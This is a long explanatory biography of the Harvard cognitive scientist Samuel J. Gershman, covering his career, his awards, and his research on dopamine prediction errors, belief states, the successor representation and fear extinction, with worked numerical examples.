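# Samuel J. Gershman: career, research and views on artificial intelligence

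## Who is Samuel Gershman, and how did he come to study the mind with mathematical models?

Samuel J. Gershman is a cognitive scientist and computational neuroscientist, and a professor in Harvard University's Department of Psychology and Center for Brain Science. He builds mathematical models of how people and animals learn, remember and make decisions, and tests them against behavior and brain activity. His laboratory studies topics from conditioning in animals to language, perception and reasoning. He has also written about artificial intelligence. His 2021 book, *What Makes Us Smart*, presents his account of human cognition.

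Most of this work draws on reinforcement learning, which describes how a learner can use rewards to work out what to do, and Bayesian inference, which describes how to revise a belief given new evidence. Gershman learned both as a student, largely from the people who trained him.

### Columbia and NYU: learning from reward

Gershman received a BA in neuroscience and behavior from Columbia University in 2007, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *2020 Janet Taylor Spence Award*, he traced his later research to a hypothesis he learned about as an undergraduate, that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal others, encodes a reward prediction error. He thought the idea was important in itself and also "a case study in how computational models could contribute" to neuroscience and psychology.

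The hypothesis comes out of reinforcement learning, a term that covers both learning from reward which actions to take and the family of algorithms that do this. Such a learner keeps an estimate of the value of each situation it may find itself in. Value means the total future reward expected from a situation, with later rewards counted for less. If the next reward is r₁, the one after it r₂, and so on, then

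V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The learner does not know these values at the start. It corrects its guesses with the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward it receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives as the learner moves from the present situation to the next one.

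In a simple example, a monkey hears a tone and then gets a squirt of juice worth 10 units, with no later reward to expect. On the first trial the tone means nothing to the monkey, so V(tone) is 0 and the juice produces an error of 10. V(tone) then changes by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of one half, V(tone) rises to 5. On the second trial the error is 10 − 5 = 5, and V(tone) rises to 7.5. Over further trials V(tone) approaches 10 and the error approaches 0. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is about 0 − 10 = −10.

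The middle term of the formula matters once a light comes on before the tone. With γ at 0.9, the step from light to tone brings no juice but leads to a tone worth 10, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Because δ is positive even though no reward has arrived, the light begins to gain value. According to the dopamine hypothesis, the firing of certain neurons follows δ. It rises briefly when things turn out better than predicted, falls when they turn out worse, and doesn't change when the animal receives a reward it fully expected.

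Gershman liked that one line of algebra could explain a good deal here. As he went further, he came to think that the idea was incomplete and that the experimental literature had many gaps. He told the Association for Psychological Science that he made supplying the missing theory one of his tasks.

Gershman started as a research assistant at New York University in 2007–2008, working for Nathaniel Daw, who builds reinforcement learning models of human and animal choice. Daw had just opened his laboratory. "For about half a year I was his entire lab!" Gershman recalled, and he credits those months of one-on-one teaching with much of what he knew when he started graduate school. Judging by their joint papers, he also learned from Daw to write down the algorithm a person might be using, compute the prediction error it would generate on every trial, and look for brain activity that tracked that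 error.

### Princeton and MIT: inferring what one cannot see

Gershman did his PhD in psychology and neuroscience at Princeton from 2008 to 2013. His advisors were Kenneth Norman, who studies memory with computer models and brain imaging, and Yael Niv, who studies reinforcement learning in people and animals. Gershman has called them terrific mentors who let him pursue many different ideas and gave him dependable guidance. With Norman he worked on how people recall lists of words and on how an old memory changes when something brings it back to mind. With Niv he worked on extinction, in which a learned response fades after the reward or shock that produced it stops coming. He later combined the two interests in *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), which he wrote with both advisors and the neuroscientist Marie Monfils.

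While at Princeton, Gershman also began to work with Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who had inspired him since his undergraduate years. Tenenbaum is a computational cognitive scientist best known for proposing that much of human thought is Bayesian inference over structured knowledge of the world. From 2013 to 2015, Gershman was a postdoctoral fellow in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where Tenenbaum and Nancy Kanwisher advised him. Kanwisher uses brain imaging to find regions of the human brain that specialize in particular jobs, such as recognizing faces. Her influence is harder to trace in his publications, which include one paper with her, a 2018 study with six other researchers on decoding the meaning of words and sentences from brain activity. Gershman has continued to work with Tenenbaum, publishing papers on perception, physical reasoning and artificial intelligence. In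 2020 he described students and postdocs moving freely between their two laboratories, which are near each other.

Bayesian inference means revising the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicts new evidence. The hypothesis's probability before the evidence is seen is called its prior. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses so that the new probabilities add up to one.

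Suppose a vending machine is either working or broken, and nobody can tell which by looking. Nine in ten such machines work. A working machine delivers the snack 95 percent of the time, and a broken one delivers it 20 percent of the time. A customer pays and gets nothing.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no snack | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
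| Broken | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.64 |

After one failure, the customer goes from being fairly confident that the machine works to thinking it is probably broken. After a second failure, with 0.64 as the new prior, the probability that it is broken rises to about 0.97.

The customer must also decide whether to put in more money, and that decision draws on both theories. Before the first failure, the chance of getting a snack was 0.875 (0.90 × 0.95 plus 0.10 × 0.20). After it, the chance is 0.47. A learner that used only prediction errors would also lower its estimate, by an amount that depends on its learning rate. If a technician then repaired the machine, the Bayesian customer could raise the estimate immediately, because it rested on a belief about the machine's condition, and that condition has changed. The simpler learner doesn't represent the machine's condition, so it would have to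 buy several more snacks to get back to the right estimate.

In an award interview, Gershman told the Association for Psychological Science that his laboratory is particularly interested in how people extract the hidden structure behind what they observe and use it to make better decisions. His earliest listed publications support this account. They are three papers from 2009: one with Daw on human reinforcement learning, one with Norman and others on a Bayesian analysis of recall, and one with Tenenbaum and Edward Vul that treats the flipping of ambiguous images as a kind of Bayesian inference.

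### Harvard

Gershman joined Harvard as an assistant professor in 2015 and became an associate professor in 2019 and a professor in 2021. He runs the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience Lab, which combines behavioral experiments, brain imaging and computer modeling. Harvard University's *Samuel Gershman, PhD* describes two lines of research. The first is about how humans and animals discover and represent the hidden states behind their observations, such as the condition of a vending machine. The second is about two learning systems that compete for control of behavior and may also cooperate. The "goal-directed" one works out what to do from a model of its surroundings, while the "habitual" one simply learns which response to make in which situation.

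At Harvard he also found an experimental partner for studying dopamine, Naoshige Uchida, a professor in the Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology. Uchida studies the neurobiology of learning and decision-making, including the midbrain dopamine system. Gershman has said that making non-trivial theoretical predictions that proved correct was critical to winning the trust of Uchida's group. One example he gave was his prediction that in some circumstances the dopamine response would not simply grow with the size of the reward.

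### Honors

Most of Gershman's honors are for early-career work, and they come from several disciplines. In 2014 he received a Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize, of which the Cognitive Science Society awards up to five a year. Each carries $10,000 and goes to someone who has recently finished a PhD, according to the society's *Glushko Dissertation Prize*. The prize is meant to promote a unified cognitive science that combines different experimental methods, formal tools and theories, according to Philosophy of Brains' *Call for Nominations* for the 2014 round.

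In 2015, the American Psychological Association's division for behavioral neuroscience and comparative psychology gave Gershman its Clever Systems Early Career Investigator Award for his work on mathematical modeling, reward processing and brain mechanisms. In 2018 he won an Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship, which supports promising early-career scientists.

That same year, Gershman's and Uchida's laboratories shared Harvard's Björkman-Strominger-Wiley Prize for Collaboration. According to Harvard MCB's *Awards Ceremony at Departmental Retreat Honors MCB Faculty, Postdocs, and Grad Students* (2018), the faculty cited three joint papers showing that dopamine activity differs between certain rewards and merely likely ones, and linking the difference to the animal's inferences about its environment. The faculty also praised the pairing of an experimentalist with a theoretician, and graduate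 student Clara Starkweather's part in both the theory and the experiments.

Gershman received two more early-career awards in 2020, though sources differ on the date of the second. The first was the Association for Psychological Science's Janet Taylor Spence Award for Transformative Early Career Contributions, which his curriculum vitae lists under the organization's former name, the American Psychological Society. According to the association's *2020 APS Spence Recipients Announced*, the award honors researchers who have, for instance, established a new paradigm or advanced work that cuts across fields. Eight people received it that year. The second was the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's Young Investigator Award, which goes to two scientists a year for outstanding early contributions. Gershman lists it under 2020, but the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Sam Gershman Wins 2019 Cognitive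 Neuroscience Society Young Investigator Award* (2019) appeared in December 2019.

In 2023 he was elected to the Society of Experimental Psychologists (listed in his curriculum vitae as the "Society of Experimental Psychology"), an honorary society founded in 1904 for leading experimentalists in North America. Washington University in St. Louis' *Dobbins named Society of Experimental Psychologists fellow* (2023) reports eight new fellows that year and 281 members in all.

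The 2024 Schmidt Sciences Polymath award differs in funding research he has yet to do. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives each winner up to $2.5 million over five years for risky work that would otherwise be hard to fund. Its *Six Professors Named Schmidt Science Polymaths* (2024) reports 117 applications for the six places. Gershman's project is a sharp change from his earlier work, which relied mainly on mathematics and computer models. He wants to know how single-celled organisms learn, because he suspects that memories may reside inside individual cells, whereas most neuroscientists place them in the strength of the connections between neurons. According to Harvard University's *Psychology Professor Samuel J. Gershman wins Polymath award*, the money will help to equip a new wet laboratory, where his group studies a pond-dwelling cell called *Stentor*,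 and to pay additional researchers.

### Present roles

Besides running his laboratory, Gershman is associate faculty at Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence and, according to the institute's *Samuel Gershman*, sits on its faculty steering committee. He is also affiliated with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT.

Gershman edits *Open Mind*, a cognitive science journal from MIT Press. His curriculum vitae lists him as editor-in-chief, while Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, describes the post as a joint one with Edward Gibson, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. The journal has been free for readers and authors since 2022, with funding help from the MIT Libraries. Gibson said in MIT Libraries' *MIT Press journal Open Mind is now free to read and publish* (2022) that even the journal's earlier, low fee had probably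 put off many cognitive scientists. Gershman was previously deputy editor of *PLOS Computational Biology* and an associate editor of *Cognitive Science*.

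## How do people and animals learn from reward, on his account?

Gershman's account keeps the reward prediction error at its center but changes what the prediction is based on. The monkey in the juice example stores one number for each situation and always knows which situation it is in. Gershman and his collaborators argue that people and animals also have some idea of what leads to what, but have to guess at facts they cannot see, including which situation they are in. In much of his work on reward, he studies how this knowledge affects the prediction and whether dopamine reflects it.

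### Habit and planning in one task

In reinforcement learning, the habitual system that Gershman's laboratory studies is called "model-free", and the goal-directed one, which plans ahead, is called "model-based". The two systems usually lead to the same action, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the systems lead to different actions.

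Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. Each round began with a choice between two symbols. One led to, say, a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen then offered two more symbols, each with its own probability of paying out money. Those probabilities drifted slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the players had to keep learning.

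Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish habit learners from planners. Suppose a player picks the left symbol, lands on the less likely blue screen, and wins. A habit learner picks left again because a win followed it. A planner now values blue more and knows that the right symbol usually leads there. If the win raises the planner's estimate for blue from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, then left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner switches to right.

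The players used both habit and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the size and direction of the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from planning. Of the 17 players, 14 showed the habit pattern, 10 showed the planning pattern, and 7 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two sets of values, planning had 39 percent of the weight for the median player.

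Researchers had associated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, with model-free learning, so its activity should have tracked the prediction errors of a learner who knew nothing about the task's structure. Surprisingly, the signal fitted better when the predictions included some planning, and people who planned more in their choices tended to show more planning in the signal. With 17 people, that correlation is rough (it accounts for about 28 percent of the variation), though a separate analysis of a different moment in each round gave a similar figure. The scanner also measures blood oxygen, which in the striatum reflects other inputs besides dopamine. Daw and colleagues acknowledged that the planning part of the signal might come from one of those inputs, and called for dopamine recordings in animals. They also suggested that the two systems could cooperate,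 with the planner's predictions training the habit system, which could later use what it had learned without any planning.

The 39 percent figure may not hold for other tasks. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, which used data from both the original task and a revised one, reports that the original gave people little incentive to plan. Planning earned more in the revised version.

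### What dopamine signals when the situation is hidden

At Harvard, Gershman and Uchida's laboratory studied the question by recording directly from mice, concentrating on hidden states. Like the customer at the vending machine, an animal that cannot tell which situation it is in can average the values of the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

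In an experiment published in 2017, Clara Starkweather, Benedicte Babayan, Uchida and Gershman applied the idea to waiting. A mouse smelled an odor and got a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one version of the task and failed to come on 10 percent of trials in the other, according to *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romeiro Pinto and colleagues, 2023).

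When a reward is certain, a long wait means it must be close, so a late drop should surprise the mouse least. When the reward may not come at all, a long wait is also evidence that the trial is empty. By the time nine-tenths of the rewards would have arrived, the probability of an empty trial has risen from 0.10 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 0.53, so a late drop is a surprise. As this reasoning predicts, dopamine responses shrank with longer waits when the reward was certain and grew with longer waits when it was not, although the two versions differed on only one trial in ten.

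The prediction Gershman singled out for the Association for Psychological Science, that dopamine would not always increase with reward size, comes from a later experiment. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) trained 11 mice on blocks of five trials. Every trial in a block delivered the same amount of sugar water, either 1 or 10 microliters. The same odor came before both amounts, so a mouse could learn which kind of block it was in only from the first drop. After more than 20 days of training, they began to include rare blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microliters. Over the whole experiment, a mouse had about 4,000 trials with each trained amount and about 42 with each new one.

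On the first trial of a new block, the mouse can't know the amount, and the dopamine response grew with the size of the drop. For the second trial, suppose that the first drop was 4 microliters, that the mouse knows of only two equally common kinds of block, with rewards of 1 and 10 microliters, and that its sense of volume is typically off by about 2 microliters. The drop is 3 microliters from the small reward and 6 from the large one. If the mouse's errors follow a bell curve, a small block is about 29 times as likely as a large one to produce that sensation. The probability of a large block is then about 0.03, and the mouse expects 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10, or about 1.3 microliters. It gets 4 again, so the prediction error is about +2.7.

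Now suppose the first drop was 6 microliters. That is closer to 10 than to 1, so the probability of a large block is 0.75 and the mouse expects 7.8. The second drop of 6 is less than expected, with an error of −1.8, so the larger reward produces the lower response.

| Reward in the block (µL) | Belief in a large block after trial 1 | Expected on trial 2 (µL) | Error with hidden states | Error with a single state |
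|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.3 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 7.8 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 10.0 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.0 | +4.5 |

The last column is for a learner that treats every trial as the same situation and always expects the average of the two trained amounts, 5.5. If it adjusted that average a little after the first trial, the errors would be smaller but would still increase linearly.

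In the mice, the neurons' response on the second trial did not rise steadily with reward size. Of the six models that Babayan and colleagues compared, only those with belief states reproduced this pattern. Licking was consistent with it too, since from the second trial to the third, mice licked more in anticipation if the intermediate reward was small and less if it was large. Poor perception of the new amounts is unlikely to explain the results, because the same neurons had responded in proportion to those amounts on the first trial. The effect varied between mice. In one it was strong on the second trial and then faded, while in another it lasted through the fifth.

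In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), which Gershman co-wrote, Qu, Tai and colleagues let mice choose between two options while the hidden state switched at random. Models that updated beliefs by Bayes' rule fitted both the choices and the dopamine release better than models that did not. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* also reports that inferred states strongly influence dopamine in a task of this type. A learner that infers the state can use the result of choosing one option to revise its estimate of the other, whereas a simple habit learner updates only the option it picked.

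### A table of what comes next

Planning adapts quickly but takes a lot of computation, and habit is cheap but slow to adapt. The successor representation is a compromise, which, according to *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, researchers originally proposed as an intermediate between the two. The learner stores a table of how often each situation is expected to follow from the present one, with later visits counted for less. Writing s for the present situation and s′ for a possible later one, the entry in the table is

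M(s, s′) = P(in s′ now) + γP(in s′ after one step) + γ²P(in s′ after two steps) + …

where each P is a probability given that the learner starts in s. The learner separately stores R(s′), the reward it collects in each situation. Value then comes from multiplying and adding:

V(s) = the sum, over all s′, of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

For example, a rat might always walk through three places in a corridor, A, B and C, in that order before the trial ends. With γ at 0.9, the table is as follows.

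| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 10 at C, the values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. The experimenter then moves the reward to B. Once the rat has seen that B now holds 10 and C nothing, it changes two entries in R, and the same table gives values of 9, 10 and 0.

A model-free learner has no table to reuse. On its first walk after the change, with a learning rate of one half, it finds no error at A and leaves V(A) at 8.1. At B it gets 10 and still expects 10 more at C, so its error is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 10 and V(B) rises to 14, well above the correct value. V(C) falls only to 5. The learner needs more walks to reach the correct values.

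The shortcut makes the rat slower to adjust when routes change. If the experimenter opened a door from A directly to C, the rat's table would still describe the old route until the rat had walked the new one, whereas a planner that saw the door could use it immediately.

In 2017 Gershman and two researchers then at the AI company DeepMind, Kimberly Stachenfeld and Matthew Botvinick, proposed that the hippocampus holds a table of this sort. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, and it contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The usual view is that a place cell signals where the animal is. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) explains that on the predictive view, the cell encodes how much the animal can expect to be at the cell's location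 in the near future. The cell for C should then follow the last column of the table and start firing while the rat is still at A. On a one-way track, its firing field should stretch backward. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman could point to earlier recordings in which rats' place fields had stretched this way as the animals got to know a track. Their case rested mostly on existing findings that the theory could explain.

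Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in people, reported in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*. They repeatedly showed participants four items in a fixed order, then presented single items from the sequence. Brain activity reflected the items that normally came after the one shown but not those before it, whereas a map of mere association would have included both.

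Where the brain holds the successor representation is less certain than the idea itself. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Gershman, Daw, Botvinick and others accept that it explains some properties of place cells in the hippocampus, but they also make a case for the prefrontal cortex, partly from studies of rats with brain lesions. Each region might hold its own version.

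### Does dopamine signal prediction errors at all?

All of this assumes that dopamine carries some kind of prediction error. In 2022 Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, challenged that assumption with a model called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In this model, animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and dopamine marks the reward as an event whose cause is worth learning.

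Looking back and looking forward can give very different answers. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, describe a case in which a cue comes before every reward but only one cue in ten leads to a reward. Looking forward from the cue, the association is 10 percent. Looking back from the reward, it is 100 percent. In ANCCR the animal stores the backward figure and uses Bayes' rule to work out the forward one:

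P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

With 100 cues and 10 rewards, that is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. If the rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero and the animal stops responding to the cue. The backward memory stays the same, because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. This would explain why animals relearn quickly once the rewards return.

Gershman, Assad, Uchida and four other colleagues (2024) responded to broader criticism of the prediction error theory in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. They took up three findings that are hard for the theory to explain: dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, it responds to sights and movements, and it influences which action the animal takes. The ramp is a problem because a familiar approach should produce no error, since V(now) already equals γV(next) at every step. They argued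 that a suitably modified prediction error explains each finding, but conceded that the theory is "in its original form, probably too simple" and that some other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation. The concession is sensible, but a theory that its defenders can modify for each new result is harder to refute. Settling the dispute required an experiment for which the two sides predicted different results.

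In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues, including Gershman and Uchida, taught 30 mice that water followed odor A 75 percent of the time. Some trials had neither odor nor water. For one group, the experimenters then gave free water on 75 percent of those blank trials. A second group got the same extra water, but always after a new odor, C. A third group continued with the original training.

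The standard measure of contingency, the chance of reward with odor A minus the chance without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups that got extra water. A backward-looking version of the measure was also identical for the two groups. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less to odor A. The dopamine response to odor A also fell much less in the mice that got the warning.

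A prediction error can account for this because the response to an odor depends on the value just before it as well as just after. For example, if odor A raises value from 1 to 7, the response should be about 6. If free water might come at any moment, the value before the odor might rise to 3, and the response would shrink to 4, even though the odor predicts just as much water as before. When odor C announces the extra water, that water is always a little further away in time, so the value before odor A rises less and the response shrinks less. ANCCR predicted similar drops in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its settings and found none that matched the data from the mice.

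Qian and colleagues' success depended on how they described the wait between trials. A prediction-error model with no representation of the wait predicted no change, and one with perfect timing predicted a drop in both groups. The best version assumed the mouse was unsure whether the next trial was about to begin. They had designed this version by hand and might have chosen its states to fit the results, so they also trained small neural networks to predict value from only the odors and rewards. The networks developed similar internal states, as Hennig and colleagues had earlier found for uncertain timing. Qian and colleagues conceded that the brain could not learn in the way they had trained the networks, and that looking back from rewards might help an animal discover what the states are. Their models also reproduced the results of a rat experiment that ANCCR's supporters had taken as evidence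 for it, reported by Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*.

A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result to reaffirm the prediction-error theory. Jeong and colleagues, from Namboodiri's laboratory, disagreed in their 2026 paper, arguing that the mice probably treated odors A and C as much the same. If so, some familiar cue still came before every reward in the warned group, which would protect the association. They note that the mice in this group learned about odor C unusually fast. The objection is fair, but it adds something to ANCCR that the original model lacked, much as Qian and colleagues had to add the right states to their model.

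The paper's new experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without reward, until it stopped responding. When the rewards returned, it relearned tone A within a few trials. Another group heard unrewarded tone A mixed with rewarded tone B. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons during tone B's rewards, the old memory of tone A survived and the mice relearned it quickly.

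In a third group, tone B's rewards came only in later sessions, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A. Relearning of tone A was still slow. ANCCR predicts this, since any reward without tone A weakens the backward association. The result is harder to explain with theories in which the animal assigns the old memory to a separate latent cause when the rewards stop, an idea central to Gershman's work on memory. On those theories, the memory should have been protected by the time tone B's rewards began. The neural-network model that Qian and colleagues favored also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

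The timing of rewards also challenges prediction-error models. Most of them learn trial by trial, so more pairings in an hour should mean more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that in mice the learning rate is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so they learn the same amount in an hour. A model of backward-looking learning explains the result. Gershman has worked on this weakness too. Gershman Lab's *Working papers* lists his 2025 article with N. Hamou and G. Reddy, *Reconciling time and prediction error theories of associative learning*.

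New evidence about the brain's wiring also supports the prediction-error account. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes mouse data from Uchida's team suggesting that dopamine neurons compute the error from the input of one type of cell in the striatum. If that holds up, the subtraction in the formula corresponds to something physical, though it would not rule out that animals sometimes learn by looking back.

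Gershman has also helped revise another part of the theory. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), including Uchida and Gershman, argue that a burst of dopamine directly drives an animal's anticipatory licking, in addition to its effect on learning. Researchers usually assume that the animal licks because it has learned a high value, and that dopamine matters only for that learning. If the paper is right, licking is a less pure measure of value than researchers have assumed in many of these experiments.

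## How does he explain memory and human error?

In Gershman's account of memory, a prediction error can change what an animal expects in a familiar situation, which alters the old memory. The error can instead lead the animal to conclude that the situation is new, in which case the old memory survives.

### Why fear comes back

A rat that hears a tone before each of several electric shocks soon freezes at the tone. If the tone then keeps sounding without a shock, the freezing fades (extinction), but this rarely lasts. The fear may return after a few weeks without any further training (spontaneous recovery), after a shock with no tone (reinstatement), or when the experimenter puts the rat back in the box where it learned the fear (renewal). A learner that kept only a single number for how strongly the tone predicts a shock would show none of this, because the missing shocks would have brought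 that number down to zero.

In *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), Gershman, Blei and Niv proposed that a rat groups similar experiences by latent cause, the hidden state it supposes produced them. In their account, the rat assigns trials that pair a tone with a shock to one cause and trials without the shock to another. The original memory stays unchanged, and the rat freezes again whenever the evidence suggests that the first cause is active.

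The rat does not know how many causes there are, so it needs a prior that allows for new ones. After t trials, the prior probabilities for the next trial are

P(old cause k) = Nₖ / (t + α)

P(new cause) = α / (t + α)

where Nₖ is the number of trials already filed under cause k, and α sets how readily the animal expects something new. Suppose that a rat has had 20 tone–shock trials, all filed under one cause, and that α is 1. Then the tone sounds and no shock follows. The old cause makes that unlikely, with a probability of 0.05. A new cause, about which the rat knows nothing, gives it a probability of 0.5.

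| Cause | Prior | Probability of no shock | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20/21 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 2/3 |
| New | 1/21 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 1/3 |

So a single missing shock leaves the old cause ahead. As more shock-free trials follow, the rat might attribute them all to the old cause or all to one new cause. If the probability of no shock stays at 0.05 under the old cause but rises with experience under the new one (from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on), the new cause reaches a probability of about 0.7 after five trials and more than 0.99 after ten. The rat could instead revise what it expects from the old cause, which would make each missing shock less surprising and keep the old cause plausible for longer.

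An earlier model, by Redish and colleagues in 2007, also let animals create new states, but mainly when outcomes kept falling short of what the animal expected. It does not explain latent inhibition, in which an animal that has often heard a tone with no consequence is slow to learn that the tone now predicts a shock. Moving the animal to a different box before the shocks begin reduces the delay, which suggests that it has started a new memory even though the outcome is more than it expected, not less. In the 2010 model, outcomes either above or below expectation can favor a new cause. Gershman and colleagues also suggested that very young animals and those with earlier damage to the hippocampus may have a limited capacity to infer new causes, which would explain why changing the box does not reduce their delay.

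### Gradual extinction

If large surprises create new memories, an experimenter should be able to weaken an old memory by keeping the surprises small. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, using rats that had heard three tones, each ending in a shock. The next day, every rat heard 24 more tones. The standard group got no shocks. The gradual group got shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group got the same number of shocks in the reverse pattern, on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No rat was shocked during the last nine tones.

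The first experiment had 16 rats in the standard group, 16 in the gradual group and 15 in the reverse group, and the test came 30 days later. The second had 8, 12 and 12 rats in those groups. They got two shocks without a tone the day after extinction, and the test came a day after the shocks. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

| Group | End of extinction, experiment 1 | 30 days later | End of extinction, experiment 2 | After two shocks |
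|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Fear jumped in the standard and reverse groups but hardly rose in the gradual group. The reverse group received as many shocks as the gradual group, so the number of shocks can't explain the difference. In the first experiment, freezing rose by only four percentage points even in the standard group, which left little for the gradual method to prevent.

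A correction further complicates the first experiment. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat they had included by mistake. They reported that both groups given shocks during extinction froze more the next day than at the end of extinction, while the standard group did not. The main result at 30 days held up, but if gradual extinction had weakened the original memory, one would expect little fear the next day too.

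Independent support came from Kennedy, Lee and colleagues at the University of New South Wales. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), they made the shocks weaker instead of rarer, lowering them from 0.8 milliamps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days before leaving them out. Across six experiments, the 46 rats given gradual extinction froze less two or three weeks later than the 47 given standard extinction. Scrambling the order of the same weak shocks did not help, and neither did dropping straight to the weakest shock.

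The benefit reversed when Kennedy and colleagues ran extinction in a different box from the original training, or three weeks after it. Those rats showed more fear at the test than rats given standard extinction. With eight rats per group, the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its direction makes sense if a change of place or a long gap is itself a reason to infer a new cause. The rat would then have learned about shocks under two causes instead of one. In a comment published with *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, a reviewer noted that an effect of context fits Gershman's 2017 version of the theory but not a rival model by Cochran and Cisler.

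### Changing an old memory

The 2017 version addresses a stranger finding. Marie Monfils, Daniela Schiller and their colleagues had reported, in rats and then in people, that one reminder tone between 10 minutes and an hour before extinction keeps the fear from returning, but that a reminder six hours before makes no difference. The usual explanation was that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so extinction can rewrite it. But the reminder is just a tone without a shock, the same as the first trial of any extinction session, so it is unclear why a pause after it should matter.

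In *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), Gershman, Monfils and colleagues proposed that the animal keeps thinking during the pause, alternating between working out which cause was active and adjusting the link between tone and shock under each cause. The change in a link is the learning rate times the probability that the cause was active times the prediction error. If the old link has a strength of 1, the learning rate is 0.3, and the old cause has a probability of 0.4, the first round lowers the link to 0.88. That makes the missing shock less surprising under the old cause, so its probability rises, perhaps to 0.5 and then 0.6. After three rounds the link is down to 0.61, and the animal is more likely to attribute the extinction trials that follow to the old cause, which weakens the link further.

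With no pause, the animal has time for only one round. With a very long pause, the main influence is the assumption that events far apart in time probably have different causes. The 2017 prior weights each past trial in inverse proportion to the time since it happened. The same rule explains spontaneous recovery. If a rat learns the fear on Monday and has extinction on Tuesday, then on Wednesday each extinction trial counts twice as much as each fear trial (1 against 1/2). Thirty days after the extinction, the weights are 1/30 and 1/31, so the extinction memory has lost nearly all its advantage.

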